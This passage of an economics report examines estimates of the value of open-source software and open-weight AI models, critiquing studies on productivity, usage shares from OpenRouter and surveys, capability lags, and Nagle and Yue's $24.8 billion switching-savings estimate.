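Nagle used several methods to address this problem. Firm fixed effects compare each company with itself in other years, which removes the effect of any lasting advantage, such as good management. Inverse probability weighting gives more weight to adopters that resemble non-adopters, and vice versa. An instrumental variable is a factor that moves a firm towards open source but doesn't otherwise affect its productivity, so economists can estimate the effect using only the adoption it causes. Nagle also added data on the quality of firms' management. None of these methods fully accounts for changes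 that coincide with adoption, such as hiring a capable new head of IT.

The gains went to a minority of firms. Companies that produce IT or use it heavily became more productive in the year they adopted, while the others saw no gain that year and only small increases later. For firms with complements such as skilled staff and related systems, a 1% increase in the use of free open-source software raised value-added productivity by 0.002% to 0.008%. If the relationship held for large changes, doubling their use would raise productivity by 0.1% to 0.6%.

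An earlier draft had put the effect at 0.093% across all firms, at least eleven times the published estimate. Nagle translated that into $2.2 million of extra value added for the average company. At the published rate, the same company would gain between $47,000 and $189,000. Nagle has replaced the older figure, though part of the drop may come from a different way of measuring use.

Both versions estimate the effect of slightly more open source at firms that already had some, so they can't be used to estimate what firms would lose if all of it disappeared.

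### The French procurement rule

Firms do not choose when the law changes, so a legal change can help identify effects that a comparison of firms cannot. In September 2012 the French prime minister, Jean-Marc Ayrault, signed Circulaire 5608 to cut costs. It told government departments to favour open-source software when they bought or substantially revised their systems. Nagle (2019), in *Government Technology Policy, Social Value, and National Competitiveness*, used the circular to study the effects of a sudden rise in demand for open-source software.

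Nagle collected changes made to public code on GitHub between 2009 and 2016 by developers in France and 20 other European countries. The data cover only users who state their location, roughly half of the total. Nagle used a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change in the other countries from the change in France to remove the effect of anything that influenced all of them equally. This gave an estimate of at least 49,659 extra contributions a month from France, or about 599,000 a year.

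French contributions might have grown faster than other countries' even without the rule, so Nagle tested this in two ways. The first, the synthetic control method, compares France with a weighted mix of other countries chosen to match it before the rule. The match was close, at 20,659 contributions a month against 20,656, and after the rule France's contributions rose above those of the mix. The second test used Italy, which passed a very similar law one month before France but never enforced it. If some wider trend had produced both the laws and the contributions, Italian contributions should have risen too, but Nagle found no detectable effect there.

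This is good evidence that the rule increased French contributions. Nagle valued them by replacement cost at nearly $20 million a year, assuming each was one line of code. Anyone in the world can use that code.

The evidence for wider benefits to France is much weaker. Nagle reports these yearly effects:

| Outcome | Effect attributed to the rule |
|---|---|
| French companies using open source | up 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points |
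| New IT start-ups | up 9% to 18% |
| People in IT jobs | up 6.6% to 14% |
| Software patent applications | down 5% to 16% |

Nagle's direct comparison of France with other countries gave a negative effect on companies' use of open source that was not distinguishable from zero. The positive range was calculated indirectly. Nagle estimated how much extra use goes with each thousand contributions and multiplied that by the contributions the rule had caused. This works only if contributions cause use, but a growing software industry would increase both even if neither caused the other.

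The same problem is easier to see in the jobs estimate, which implies that each new French contributor on GitHub led to between 48 and 102 new IT workers. Nagle explains that GitHub captures only some of the new contributors, while the jobs data cover everyone. But it is at least as likely that something else raised French IT employment at the same time, such as La French Tech, a state programme for start-ups launched in 2013. The Italian test cannot rule this out because Nagle ran it on contributions, not on jobs or start-ups.

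### Growth estimates for whole countries

Comparing firms misses benefits that spread beyond the firm, such as a supplier's lower prices or the skills that programmers take to their next job. Comparing countries can capture these benefits but makes it harder to separate cause from effect. Rich countries have more programmers, so higher GDP may increase open-source activity, as well as open-source activity increasing GDP.

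European officials and campaigners most often quote the figure that open source is worth €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the EU. It comes from *The impact of Open Source Software and Hardware on technological independence*, a 2021 study for the European Commission by Blind, Böhm and colleagues. Changelog's *Open source software can potentially increase EU’s GDP by over $100 billion* summarises the inputs as at least 260,000 contributors in the EU in 2018, who together wrote as much code as 16,000 full-time developers.

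GitHub's *Open source creates value, but how do you measure it?* (2022) reports a projection that 10% more contributors in the EU would raise its GDP by 0.4% to 0.6%. In 2018 the EU, which still included Britain, had a GDP of about €16 trillion, so the projected gain is €64 billion to €96 billion. Dividing that range by 16,000 developers gives €4 million to €6 million per developer per year, so it must be an estimate of the effect on GDP, not a labour cost.

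The match is so close that the headline range is probably the value of a 10% increase in contributors, not the value of all open source to the EU. The phrase "can potentially increase" in Changelog's title fits that reading. If so, it is wrong to quote the range as what open source contributes today, and doing so probably understates that contribution.

Blind and Schubert, who both worked on the Commission's study, later estimated the larger quantity by relating countries' GDP to the world's stock of open-source software and to each country's own contributions. They conclude that GDP in the average country would be 2.2% lower in the long run if no country contributed. For an economy the size of the EU's in 2018, that would be about €350 billion a year.

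Others have restated the claim less precisely. CIRCLE's *Open Source Software-policy can influence the global economy* (2023) puts open source's contribution at about 2.2% of world GDP. But the 2.2% is an average across countries, which can differ from the effect on the world economy. If the world consisted of a $90 trillion economy that would lose 1% and a $10 trillion economy that would lose 3.4%, the average loss per country would be 2.2%, but the world would lose 1.24%.

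Even in its original form, the estimate is hard to test. Every country can draw on nearly the same world stock of open-source software in a given year, so the stock's effect shows up mainly as a change over time. Broadband, smartphones and cloud computing spread in the same years. Economists can control for some of these, but because the stock grows every year, its estimated effect will tend to include the effects of other things that grew at the same time.

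Blind and Schubert also found, in a less quoted result that is more useful for policy, that smaller countries lost GDP from their own contributions to open software because the knowledge spilled over to other countries. They still gained overall because of the rest of the world's contributions. The losses were smaller in countries that do more research and patenting. A small country's government could therefore reasonably want open software to exist but hesitate to fund it.

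### What the releasing firm gains

In *The Private Value of Open-Source Innovation*, Emery, Lim and Ye estimated how much shareholders gain when a company gives its code away. They used an event study, which compares how a company's share price moves around an event with how it would normally have moved. They multiplied the unusual part of the movement by the company's market value to get the shareholders' gain. Their estimate is $849,000 per project and $909 billion in total, which implies about 1.07 million projects.

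Such a small effect is very hard to see in share prices. If a company is worth $100 billion and its shares typically move by 1% a day for unrelated reasons, its value moves by $1 billion a day, more than a thousand times the value of the average project. Averaging over many releases divides the noise by the square root of their number, but with 1.07 million independent releases the noise would still be about $970,000. The estimate must therefore rely on smaller companies, where the noise in dollars is lower, or on assumptions about how the values are distributed.

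Timing is another difficulty, because a company may publish code when it launches a product or announces a strategy, and investors may be reacting to the launch or announcement. Huang heads one section of comments "Correlational not Causal" in *Discussion*, a set of conference slides on the study.

Even if the $909 billion is right, it doesn't measure the value of open source to society. It leaves out everything outside users gain. It also includes transfers, because a company gains value when its free software takes customers from a rival, while the rival loses value. It would be a mistake to add the figure to Hoffmann and colleagues' $8.8 trillion or to treat the two as rival estimates.

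*Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models*, the closest work on models, estimates that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of the short-term costs to the model's owner. Later gains would have to make up the difference to justify a release. Like the stock-market study, this paper concerns the owner's payoff.

All of these studies take firms' behaviour as given, but a new policy will change it. If a government pays for open-source development, companies might contribute less because the work is already done, or more because the project has become more useful to them. An industry model describes how each firm chooses its contribution given what the others do, and can be used to recalculate those choices under a different policy. *Open Source Software Production* (Gortmaker, 2025), a Harvard dissertation in industrial organisation, examines firms' responses to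 growing government involvement. The answers depend on how well the model describes firms' motives, but analysts of release restrictions need the same kind of reasoning because laboratories and hosts would also adjust.

### From code to weights

Some of this evidence probably carries over to open-weight models. Complements should matter at least as much, because a company that runs its own model needs specialised chips and people who can operate them. The gains may therefore again go mainly to firms that already use a lot of IT. The spillovers across borders carry over too, because a model released in one country is available everywhere, and the country that paid for its training captures only part of the benefit.

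The numbers themselves do not carry over, and the cost of running a model is only one reason.

- Contributions drive the French and European estimates. Thousands of people improve a popular software project, and some of them learn a trade by doing so. A single laboratory usually trains an open-weight model. Outsiders can adapt their own copies, but they rarely send back changes to the original weights, so there is no obvious quantity to put in place of the contributor count.
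- Losing the whole stock of open-source software would leave firms without much of the infrastructure that paid software also depends on, whereas most users of open-weight models could turn to closed ones.
- The firm data end in 2009, and the country estimates describe the long-run effect of a stock that programmers built over decades. Models go out of date in months.

A direct estimate would avoid these translations, but none of the studies discussed here separates the productivity effect of open weights from that of AI in general. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite several experiments in which generative AI made people in particular occupations work faster or better, but those experiments compare work with AI to work without it. For a rule on open-weight releases, the relevant comparison is usually between an open-weight model and the closed model the firm would otherwise use.

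A firm's gain from using AI can be much larger than its gain from open weights. Suppose a firm with $10 million of value added gains 5%, or $500,000, from using AI. It then switches from a closed model that costs $100,000 a year to an equally good open-weight one that costs $20,000. Open weights have added $80,000, or 0.8%, so crediting them with the full 5% would overstate their effect about sixfold. Now suppose a hospital with the same value added and the same 5% gain may not send patient records to an outside company, so it can use AI only by running a model on its own machines. The hospital's full gain depends on open weights, unless a closed developer offers to install its model on those machines.

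To isolate the effect of open-weight models, a researcher would need a group of firms whose access to them changed while their access to closed models stayed the same. The unexpected release of a strong open-weight model comes close, because only firms already equipped to run it can benefit at once. The researcher could compare these firms with the others before and after the release. The equipped firms would probably be more productive to begin with, as in Nagle's data, so the comparison would need similar safeguards. The researcher would also need data on which models each firm runs, including firms that use their own hardware.

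## How much open-weight models are used, and how far they trail closed ones

Nobody has a complete record of which models people run, so analysts estimate the use of open-weight models from download counts, the traffic of companies that route requests to many models, surveys and payment data. Estimates of their market share range from a tenth to well over half, mainly because the sources count different things. Almost all the sources miss people who run a model on their own machines.

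### Downloads

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT, using download counts from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Their downloads totaled 2.04 billion by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million of these and Meta's Llama for 476 million.

Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download. A software team whose automated tests fetch a model every time someone edits the code can add hundreds of downloads without putting the model to use, while a bank that fetches a model once and offers it to 50,000 employees adds one. Hosting companies keep their own copies, so thousands of their customers may add almost nothing to the count.

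About three quarters of the downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are cheap to run and convenient for testing. Lambert and Brand note that a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion.

Downloads show fairly well which models developers are picking up, but they are a poor measure of how much those models are used. Llama is still second in total downloads, but its share of the tokens that OpenRouter's leading open models processed fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero that August. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, had 27.2% of those tokens by January 2026 without a comparable number of downloads. Lambert and Brand still find that downloads and traffic show the same broad trends, including the rise of Chinese models.

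### Tokens on OpenRouter

OpenRouter counts the tokens that users send and models return. In 2025 it handled about 1% of the market. Its users are developers who chose a service built for switching between models, so they are probably quicker than most to try a cheap new one. The count leaves out consumer apps, models that firms run themselves, and sales that model developers make directly or through cloud companies.

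Token counts also reflect the length of a job more than its value. A coding agent typically sends the whole conversation back to the model at each step. If the conversation averages 50,000 tokens, a 100-step job uses 5 million tokens from a single typed request. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that programming makes up half of the OpenRouter tokens whose purpose is known. The counts include free versions of models, so some tokens bring in no revenue.

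Nagle and Yue found that open models averaged about 21% of OpenRouter's tokens and 4% of its revenue between May and September 2025. Demirer and colleagues put the token share at about 48%. The estimates probably differ because they cover different periods and classify models differently. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) calculates that the models in that 48% accounted for about 15% of what users paid.

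In June 2026 the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz reported that open models accounted for 69.1% of OpenRouter's tokens. That percentage covers only the models named in OpenRouter's data and leaves out the many smaller ones. Figures from September give a sense of how much this omission matters. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) lists 80.1 trillion tokens for the ten leading models in the week to 9 September. The whole platform handled 127 trillion in the overlapping week of 7 to 13 September, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), so the top ten's share was roughly 63%.

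One of the ten models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, is closed. Tencent's Hy4 was a preview version, and it is unclear whether Tencent had published its weights. The other eight belong to model families that their developers release openly.

| Models counted as open | Share of the top ten's tokens | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The eight, without Hy4 | 59% | 37% |
| The eight and Hy4 | 84% | 53% |

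Leaving out models outside the top ten greatly changes the estimated share of tokens that go to open models. To reach two thirds of all tokens, open models would need 37% of the tokens outside the top ten if Hy4 counts as open, and 79% if it doesn't. The ranking alone isn't enough to determine the open share, but other evidence makes two thirds plausible. The brokerage CLSA put Chinese models, most of which are open-weight, at about 65% of OpenRouter's tokens in September, according to Sina's *里昂：中国AI模型占token用量份额升至约65%* (2026).

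CLSA also found that open-weight models took 29% of the revenue, compared with Nagle and Yue's 4% a year earlier. This change is more important for estimating value, because it shows that customers now pay substantial sums for these models.

OpenRouter processed 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, about 29 times as many as in the same week of 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). So its share of the whole market may no longer be close to 1%.

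### What companies report and what they pay

The best-known figure on business use is much less favourable to open models. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in an annual report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, estimated that Anthropic had 40% of the market for model access among American enterprises, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, a combined 88%. Open-weight models had 11%, down from 19% in 2024, and Chinese open-weight models had 1%.

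Menlo and an independent research firm surveyed 495 people who make decisions about AI at American companies in November 2025. Respondents gave the share of their AI workloads that ran on each model. Tully and colleagues weighted the answers by the scale of each company's applications and compared the results with published revenues. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and OpenRouter, so it has a financial interest in closed models and in the marketplace where open ones do best.

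Another venture capital firm, a16z, surveyed technology chiefs at large companies and estimated OpenAI's share of spending at about 56%, twice Menlo's figure. Closed models dominate in both surveys, but the disagreement over OpenAI is a reason for caution about the exact percentages.

Payment records don't rely on respondents' memory. Ramp provides company cards and tracks its customers' spending on AI. It found that 6.1% of businesses that bought AI in July 2026 paid for a platform that serves open models, up from 4.5% in January (Fortune, 2026). This share counts every business equally, whether it spends $50 or $5 million, and it misses firms that get open models through a large cloud company's general bill.

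The web-hosting company Vercel runs a gateway similar to OpenRouter, mainly for applications that companies already run. In July 2026 open-weight models processed 36% of its tokens and accounted for 8.6% of the spending, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Anthropic received 65% of the spending for 30% of the tokens. Vercel counts only four laboratories as open-weight (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai), so its open-weight shares exclude Qwen and the American open models. It also values every request at the developer's list price, even if the customer paid less.

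| Source and period | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May to September 2025 (Nagle and Yue) | 21% | 4% |
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | under 4% |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| OpenRouter, September 2026 (CLSA) | 65% (Chinese models only) | 29% |

None of these sources would show how much the hospital in the previous section's example uses the model it runs on its own machines. The hospital adds one download, sends no tokens through a gateway and pays no host. A survey that included the hospital could record that it uses the model, but not how much. This gap matters because users like the hospital, who cannot send their data elsewhere, may gain the most per token.

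### How 88% and two thirds can both be true

Menlo's survey and the OpenRouter data differ partly because the survey covers American enterprises in November 2025, while Tunguz's figure covers developers around the world in June 2026, after a year of very fast growth in the use of open models.

Price accounts for much of the rest of the difference, because a market can spend a small share of its money on open-weight models and still get a large share of its tokens from them. If open-weight tokens cost a tenth as much as closed ones, a market that spends 11% of its money on open models gets 55% of its tokens from them. If they cost a fifth as much, which is close to the 80% discount that CLSA reports for Chinese models, the token share is 38%.

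The 11% only approximates open models' share of spending. It weights workloads by company size, which may overstate what open models earn, because a firm that runs half of its workloads on a cheap model spends much less than half of its model budget on it. Multiplying the 11% by Menlo's estimate that companies spent $12.5 billion on access to models in 2025 would not give open models' revenue either, because that total leaves out payments to the hosts that serve many of them.

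### Chinese models and company trials

Chinese models account for most of the recent growth in open-weight models. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 had 1.15 billion downloads to the American models' 723 million. Chinese models were also the base for 70% of the new fine-tuned and adapted models that Lambert and Brand counted in February 2026, up from 10% in November 2023. Tully and colleagues attribute the fall in enterprise use of open models during 2025 partly to the American model family Llama, which had no major release after April.

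Use is concentrated in a few models. In the week to 22 November 2026, two versions of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed 80 trillion tokens, or 38% of all tokens on OpenRouter. The three American models among the nine most-used models had 9%.

American companies sent about 58% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models in July 2026, three times the share in mid-January, according to Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*. Price is the obvious attraction. DeepSeek's V4-Pro costs about a twelfth as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and has similar benchmark scores, according to Fortune (2026). In a November 2026 report, the Republican chairs of two US House committees called the trend a security risk.

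It is harder to tell how many companies have gone beyond trying these models. Tully and colleagues name two early cases: Airbnb relies heavily on Qwen for features its customers use, and the coding tool Cursor built its own model on it. By June 2026, about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers had at least one open-weight model in production, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). Open-weight models' share of tokens on the gateway reached 62% on 22 August. If only a minority of customers use these models, a few heavy users probably account for much of the traffic.

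Developers' answers also suggest that trials outnumber finished products. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open AI, published survey results in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The research firm SlashData questioned 1,494 developers in May 2026, according to Carey in *Mozilla Report*. Of those who used AI models, 79% used open ones, 71% used closed ones and half used both. But open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla blames on the tools for deploying them. The most common complaints were the cost of computing (27%), security and compliance (26%) and maintenance (24%), while 17% said the models did not perform well enough.

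### Measuring the capability lag

How much a closed model's price is worth paying depends on how far the open alternative trails it. Researchers usually express this capability lag in months, and calculate it in three steps:

1. Choose a measure of ability that works for models of different ages, such as an index of benchmark scores.
2. Record the best score to date, separately for open-weight and closed models.
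3. Find when a closed model first reached the best open model's current score. The time since then is the lag.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Mozilla reports that open-weight models have trailed closed ones on the index by an average of 8 points, which Epoch AI equates to about four months. On 1 September 2026 the gap was 5 points, or about two and a half months at the same rate.

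Mozilla made its own estimate of the lag using data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in the hours a human expert would need. Mozilla found that the best closed model's horizon was 1.74 times the best open model's, and that closed models' horizons were doubling every 5.5 months. A factor of 1.74 is about 0.8 of a doubling, which gives a lag of 0.8 × 5.5, or 4.4 months.

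The same fit has open models doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months, which is hard to believe because distillation helps a developer catch up but not pull ahead. The fit is better evidence of the size of the recent gap than of how the gap will change.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills. The lag need not be the same for every ability, since a developer that focuses on coding can be nearly level there but well behind elsewhere.

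The measured gap also depends on the date, because it narrows suddenly when a strong open model appears and widens again with the next closed one. Carey reports that GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on command-line tasks, compared with 67.9% for the best open model. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and in the September edition of Mozilla's report K3 scored 88.3, compared with 88.8 for OpenAI's Sol. A lag measured the day before such a release can be several times the lag measured the day after, so averages over a year or more are more reliable. These estimates also compare only released models, so they understate the distance to the real frontier if a laboratory uses a stronger model internally before selling it.

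### Equal scores and unequal work

Mozilla puts the best open model only two or three points behind the closed leaders on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores on standard tests. The gap is much larger on some kinds of work. In a test of professional tasks graded by experts, Anthropic's Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points, which by the usual formula means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. When models had to find several facts scattered through a million tokens of text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%.

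Benchmarks can hide such differences. Most benchmark tasks are short and have answers that a program can check, whereas a job at a company may involve long documents, vague instructions and no checks until the end. Developers know the popular tests and can train their models to do well on them. Most of the comparisons Mozilla collected also came from the companies selling the models.

Small differences in reliability also grow over a long job. Suppose one model completes 87% of steps correctly and another 81%. If a job has five steps that must all succeed, the better model finishes it about half the time and the other about a third. A user who has to find and repair each failure could easily spend more on staff than the cheaper model saves on tokens.

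*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that, in late 2025, hosts of the same open-weight model differed in the length of text they accepted, in compatibility and in how they handled errors. A firm using the same weights may therefore get worse results than the published score.

Customers of Vercel's gateway can change models by editing one line of code, yet many keep paying for Anthropic's models, whose tokens cost 4.4 times the average for all other developers. In coding, the gateway's largest use, Anthropic received more than 80% of the spending, while DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens. This suggests that many buyers think Anthropic's models are worth the higher price on harder tasks. Habit and caution may also explain some of the spending, as Nagle and Yue suspect.

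### From use to value

Customers who choose an open-weight model when closed ones are available through the same connection presumably expect to be better off with it. Adoption on this scale is therefore good evidence that open-weight models have some value to their users.

Users' spending gives a minimum for what open models are worth to them, because they would not pay more than they valued the output. CLSA estimated that by the end of September 2026 customers were spending on models through OpenRouter at a rate of more than $1.5 billion a year. The open models' 29% share of that is about $435 million. This figure leaves out consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay.

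Two firms can have identical downloads, token use and payments for an open-weight model but gain very different amounts from it. Suppose each runs a billion tokens a month on the same model and pays $200. One could have had equally good results from another model for $220, so it gains $20. The other would have paid $2,000 for a closed model, so it gains $1,800.

Growth in use is just as hard to interpret. On Vercel's gateway, tokens rose by 59% in July 2026 and spending by 37%. Some of the extra tokens probably replaced closed models, some went to jobs that nobody would have run at closed-model prices, and some may have come from agents rereading more text to do the same work. The gain per token differs in each case. Estimating it requires prices, an allowance for quality and an assumption about what each user would otherwise have run, which Nagle and Yue had to supply to convert OpenRouter's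 traffic into dollars.

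## Savings from switching to open models: the $24.8 billion estimate

In a working paper of November 2025, Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue converted OpenRouter's traffic into dollars and scaled the result up to the whole market. They estimated that users of closed models could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by moving to open models that were cheaper and scored higher on benchmarks. The paper also gives a much smaller, less quoted estimate of what users of open models would lose without them. Nagle is a research scientist at MIT and chief economist of the Linux Foundation, and Yue is an assistant professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology.

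### Prices and tokens on OpenRouter

Nagle and Yue collected daily figures for the models on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. For each model they recorded how many tokens users sent, how many the model returned, and what each host charged for both. Where several hosts offered the same model, they used the lowest price above zero, and they say that the median price leads to the same conclusions. They then matched the models to their scores on four benchmarks:

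- GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions
- MMLU Pro, which tests knowledge in 14 subjects, from law to physics
- LiveCodeBench, a collection of problems from programming contests
- LM Arena, where people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one

That summer, the average price per million tokens, weighted by use, was $1.86 for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, which is 87% less. Demirer and colleagues found nearly the same difference between open and closed models with equal scores, so better quality does not explain the gap. In the week of 14 September, closed models from the ten largest developers earned $4.2 million on OpenRouter, including $2.7 million for Anthropic, and open ones earned $142,000.

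### How much less people use open models

Closed models might be more popular simply because they score higher. To allow for this, Nagle and Yue ran a regression on July 2025 data, with one observation per model:

log(tokens) = β₁ × log(price) + β₂ × benchmark scores + β₃ × open

The coefficient β₃ is the difference in use between an open and a closed model with the same price and benchmark scores. Its estimates range from −1.0 to −2.1, depending on which benchmarks the equation includes. Because the equation is in logarithms, open models processed 63% to 88% fewer tokens than comparable closed models (e^−1.0 is 0.37, and e^−2.1 is 0.12).

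Open models are usually cheaper than closed ones, however, and the lower price attracts use. In the version that controls for test scores from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, open models cost 74% less than closed ones with equal scores, and a model that cost 1% less had about 0.9% more use. Combining the coefficients (−1.135 + 0.90 × 1.361 = 0.09) gives an open model about 9% more use than a closed model with the same scores. Across the four versions for which Nagle and Yue's appendix gives the necessary numbers, the result ranges from 34% less use to 44% more.

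The typical open model was therefore used about as much as a closed model of equal ability, and the 63% to 88% is the extra use that would be expected from its low price but did not occur. This is compatible with closed models accounting for four fifths of all tokens, because the regression counts each model once, however popular it is. Nagle and Yue call the regressions descriptive and do not claim that openness itself puts users off. When they allowed the effect of benchmark scores to differ between open and closed models, the coefficient was still negative but no longer statistically significant.

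### Moving users to a cheaper and better model

In Nagle and Yue's example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cost $2.00 per million tokens and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 235B cost $0.18. Qwen scored higher on GPQA (0.75 against 0.67) and LiveCodeBench (0.52 against 0.46), yet GPT-4.1 was used orders of magnitude more.

Their simulation applies the same comparison to every closed model:

1. For each week from June to August 2025, take each closed model and look for open models that cost less and scored higher on one chosen benchmark.
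2. If there are none, leave the closed model's users where they are.
3. If there are several, pick the one with the highest score, the lowest price or the best ratio of performance to price.
4. Move all of the closed model's tokens to that open model and record the fall in cost.

Three ways of picking and four benchmarks make twelve runs. On average, 79% of closed-model tokens had a better and cheaper open alternative, and average prices fell by these amounts:

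| Open model chosen | GPQA | LM Arena | LiveCodeBench | MMLU Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 61.9% | 68.9% | 76.1% | 57.4% |
| Best value | 68.9% | 70.6% | 80.0% | 65.5% |
| Lowest price | 71.7% | 74.7% | 84.6% | 68.3% |

Nagle and Yue use three of these, 57.4%, 70.6% and 80.0%, as their low, middle and high cases. They say the 80.0% comes from choosing the lowest price, but in their appendix it comes from choosing the best value, and choosing the lowest price gives up to 84.6%. Their high case is therefore slightly too low.

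The switching rule favors open models. Each run uses a single benchmark, so a company that uses a closed model to write code may switch because an open one answers more science questions. A win by any margin is enough. When Nagle and Yue picked the cheapest open model that beat the closed one on LM Arena, the average score rose by only 0.8%, yet all the eligible tokens moved. Requiring an open model to win on all four benchmarks would have moved at most about 71% of the tokens, the share that qualified on GPQA alone.

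### From OpenRouter to the whole market

OpenRouter's users spent $49 million in the 14 weeks of the simulation, a rate of $182 million a year. Savings of 57.4% to 80.0% would be $104 million to $146 million a year. To estimate savings beyond OpenRouter, Nagle and Yue needed the size of the whole market for access to models.

They started from Menlo Ventures' estimates that companies spent $3.5 billion in 2024 and $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. They assumed exponential growth and found the curve that matches both totals. On that curve, spending grows tenfold every year and reaches $26.7 billion in the second half of 2025, so the year's total is $35.1 billion. Multiplying by the three savings rates gives:

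- $35.1 billion × 57.4% = $20.1 billion
- $35.1 billion × 70.6% = $24.8 billion
- $35.1 billion × 80.0% = $28.1 billion

Nagle and Yue sized the market in two other ways. They estimated that OpenRouter handled 0.43% of the tokens Google reported processing, which implies a market of $42.7 billion. They estimated its share of OpenAI's API revenue (from selling models directly to developers) at 0.30%, which implies $60.4 billion. With an 80.0% saving, the larger market gives estimated savings of $48.3 billion, the top of the range they report.

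The $60.4 billion market estimate is hard to believe. Nagle and Yue put OpenAI's API revenue at a fifth of its total revenue of $10 billion to $12 billion a year, so at most $2.4 billion. That would be less than 4% of the market, whereas Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated that OpenAI had 25% of enterprise use. Most of OpenAI's customers probably buy from it directly, so OpenRouter handles an unusually small share of its sales, and dividing by that share inflates the market estimate.

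The preferred estimate of $35.1 billion depends heavily on the choice of growth curve. Nagle and Yue report that a straight line through the same two totals gives $21.2 billion and a power curve gives $24.9 billion. The straight line describes the past poorly because it gives negative spending in early 2024, but the power curve does not have this problem. They also treated Menlo's figure differently from the other two. OpenRouter's share of the first-half total was 1.06%, and dividing $182 million by that share gives a market of $17.2 billion.

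A more serious problem is that it is unclear what the $8.4 billion measures. Menlo Ventures' press release, *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025), describes it as spending in the first six months of the year, and Nagle and Yue read it that way. Three weeks after their draft, Tully and colleagues at Menlo put spending for the whole of 2025 at $12.5 billion. If both figures are right, spending in the second half was $4.1 billion, about half as much as in the first, even though the market was growing fast. More likely, the $8.4 billion was a yearly rate reached by mid-2025, or Menlo changed what it counts. If the yearly rate rose from $3.5 billion in January to $8.4 billion in July and kept growing by the same percentage each month, the total for the year would be about $9.5 billion, which is still below $12.5 billion.

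The $12.5 billion is probably too low as a worldwide figure, because Menlo surveyed only American companies and left out what they paid cloud companies for running models. Gartner (2025), a research firm, forecast worldwide spending on generative AI models of $14.2 billion for the year. Estimates vary greatly with the definitions used, and three widely cited figures for companies' AI spending in 2025 differ by a factor of 40 (Dubach, *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*).

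| Market size for 2025 | How estimated | Saving at 57.4% | At 70.6% | At 80.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60.4 billion | OpenAI's API revenue | $34.7bn | $42.6bn | $48.3bn |
| $42.7 billion | Google's tokens | $24.5bn | $30.2bn | $34.2bn |
| $35.1 billion | Menlo, exponential curve | $20.1bn | $24.8bn | $28.1bn |
| $24.9 billion | Menlo, power curve | $14.3bn | $17.6bn | $19.9bn |
| $21.2 billion | Menlo, straight line | $12.2bn | $15.0bn | $17.0bn |
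| $14.2 billion | Gartner's forecast | $8.2bn | $10.0bn | $11.4bn |
| $12.5 billion | Menlo, full-year estimate | $7.2bn | $8.8bn | $10.0bn |

A market size of $12 billion to $25 billion is easier to defend than $35.1 billion, and using it lowers the middle estimate of savings to between $9 billion and $18 billion before any other correction. Quoting $24.8 billion to three digits can obscure Nagle and Yue's warning that their market sizes are order-of-magnitude estimates.

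Scaling up also assumes that the whole market resembles OpenRouter. Nagle and Yue reply that OpenRouter's users are unusually willing to try open models, so the waste elsewhere should be greater and their estimate is conservative. But closed models already earned 96% of the money on OpenRouter, so the saving would be only a few per cent larger even if everyone else used closed models exclusively. Big companies that negotiate discounts from closed developers have less to save than the listed prices suggest, which would make the total smaller.

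### If open models vanished

Nagle and Yue also estimated the reverse case, in which the open models are removed and each one's users move to the cheapest closed model that scored at least as high. Those users' extra spending would equal 1.0% to 3.5% of OpenRouter's revenue. In a $35.1 billion market, that is $350 million to $1.23 billion a year, at most a twentieth of the $24.8 billion estimate.

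The result is so small partly because open models earned only about 4.2% of OpenRouter's revenue, and partly because their users had cheap alternatives. The extra spending would have raised these users' bills by about 24% to 84%. This is far less than the increase from $0.23 to $1.86, because inexpensive closed models such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite score as well as many open ones.

This realised value is the more relevant of the two estimates for a ban on open models, because a ban would remove only the savings that users already make. A rule that stopped new releases but left existing weights in circulation would at first cost current users less than a full ban, but the cost would rise as those models fell behind.

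The reverse simulation overstates some losses. The replacement models score at least as high as the ones they replace, so part of the extra money buys better quality. Some users would also give up the task instead of paying more, and they would lose less than the rise in price. But it omits several things that could matter more:

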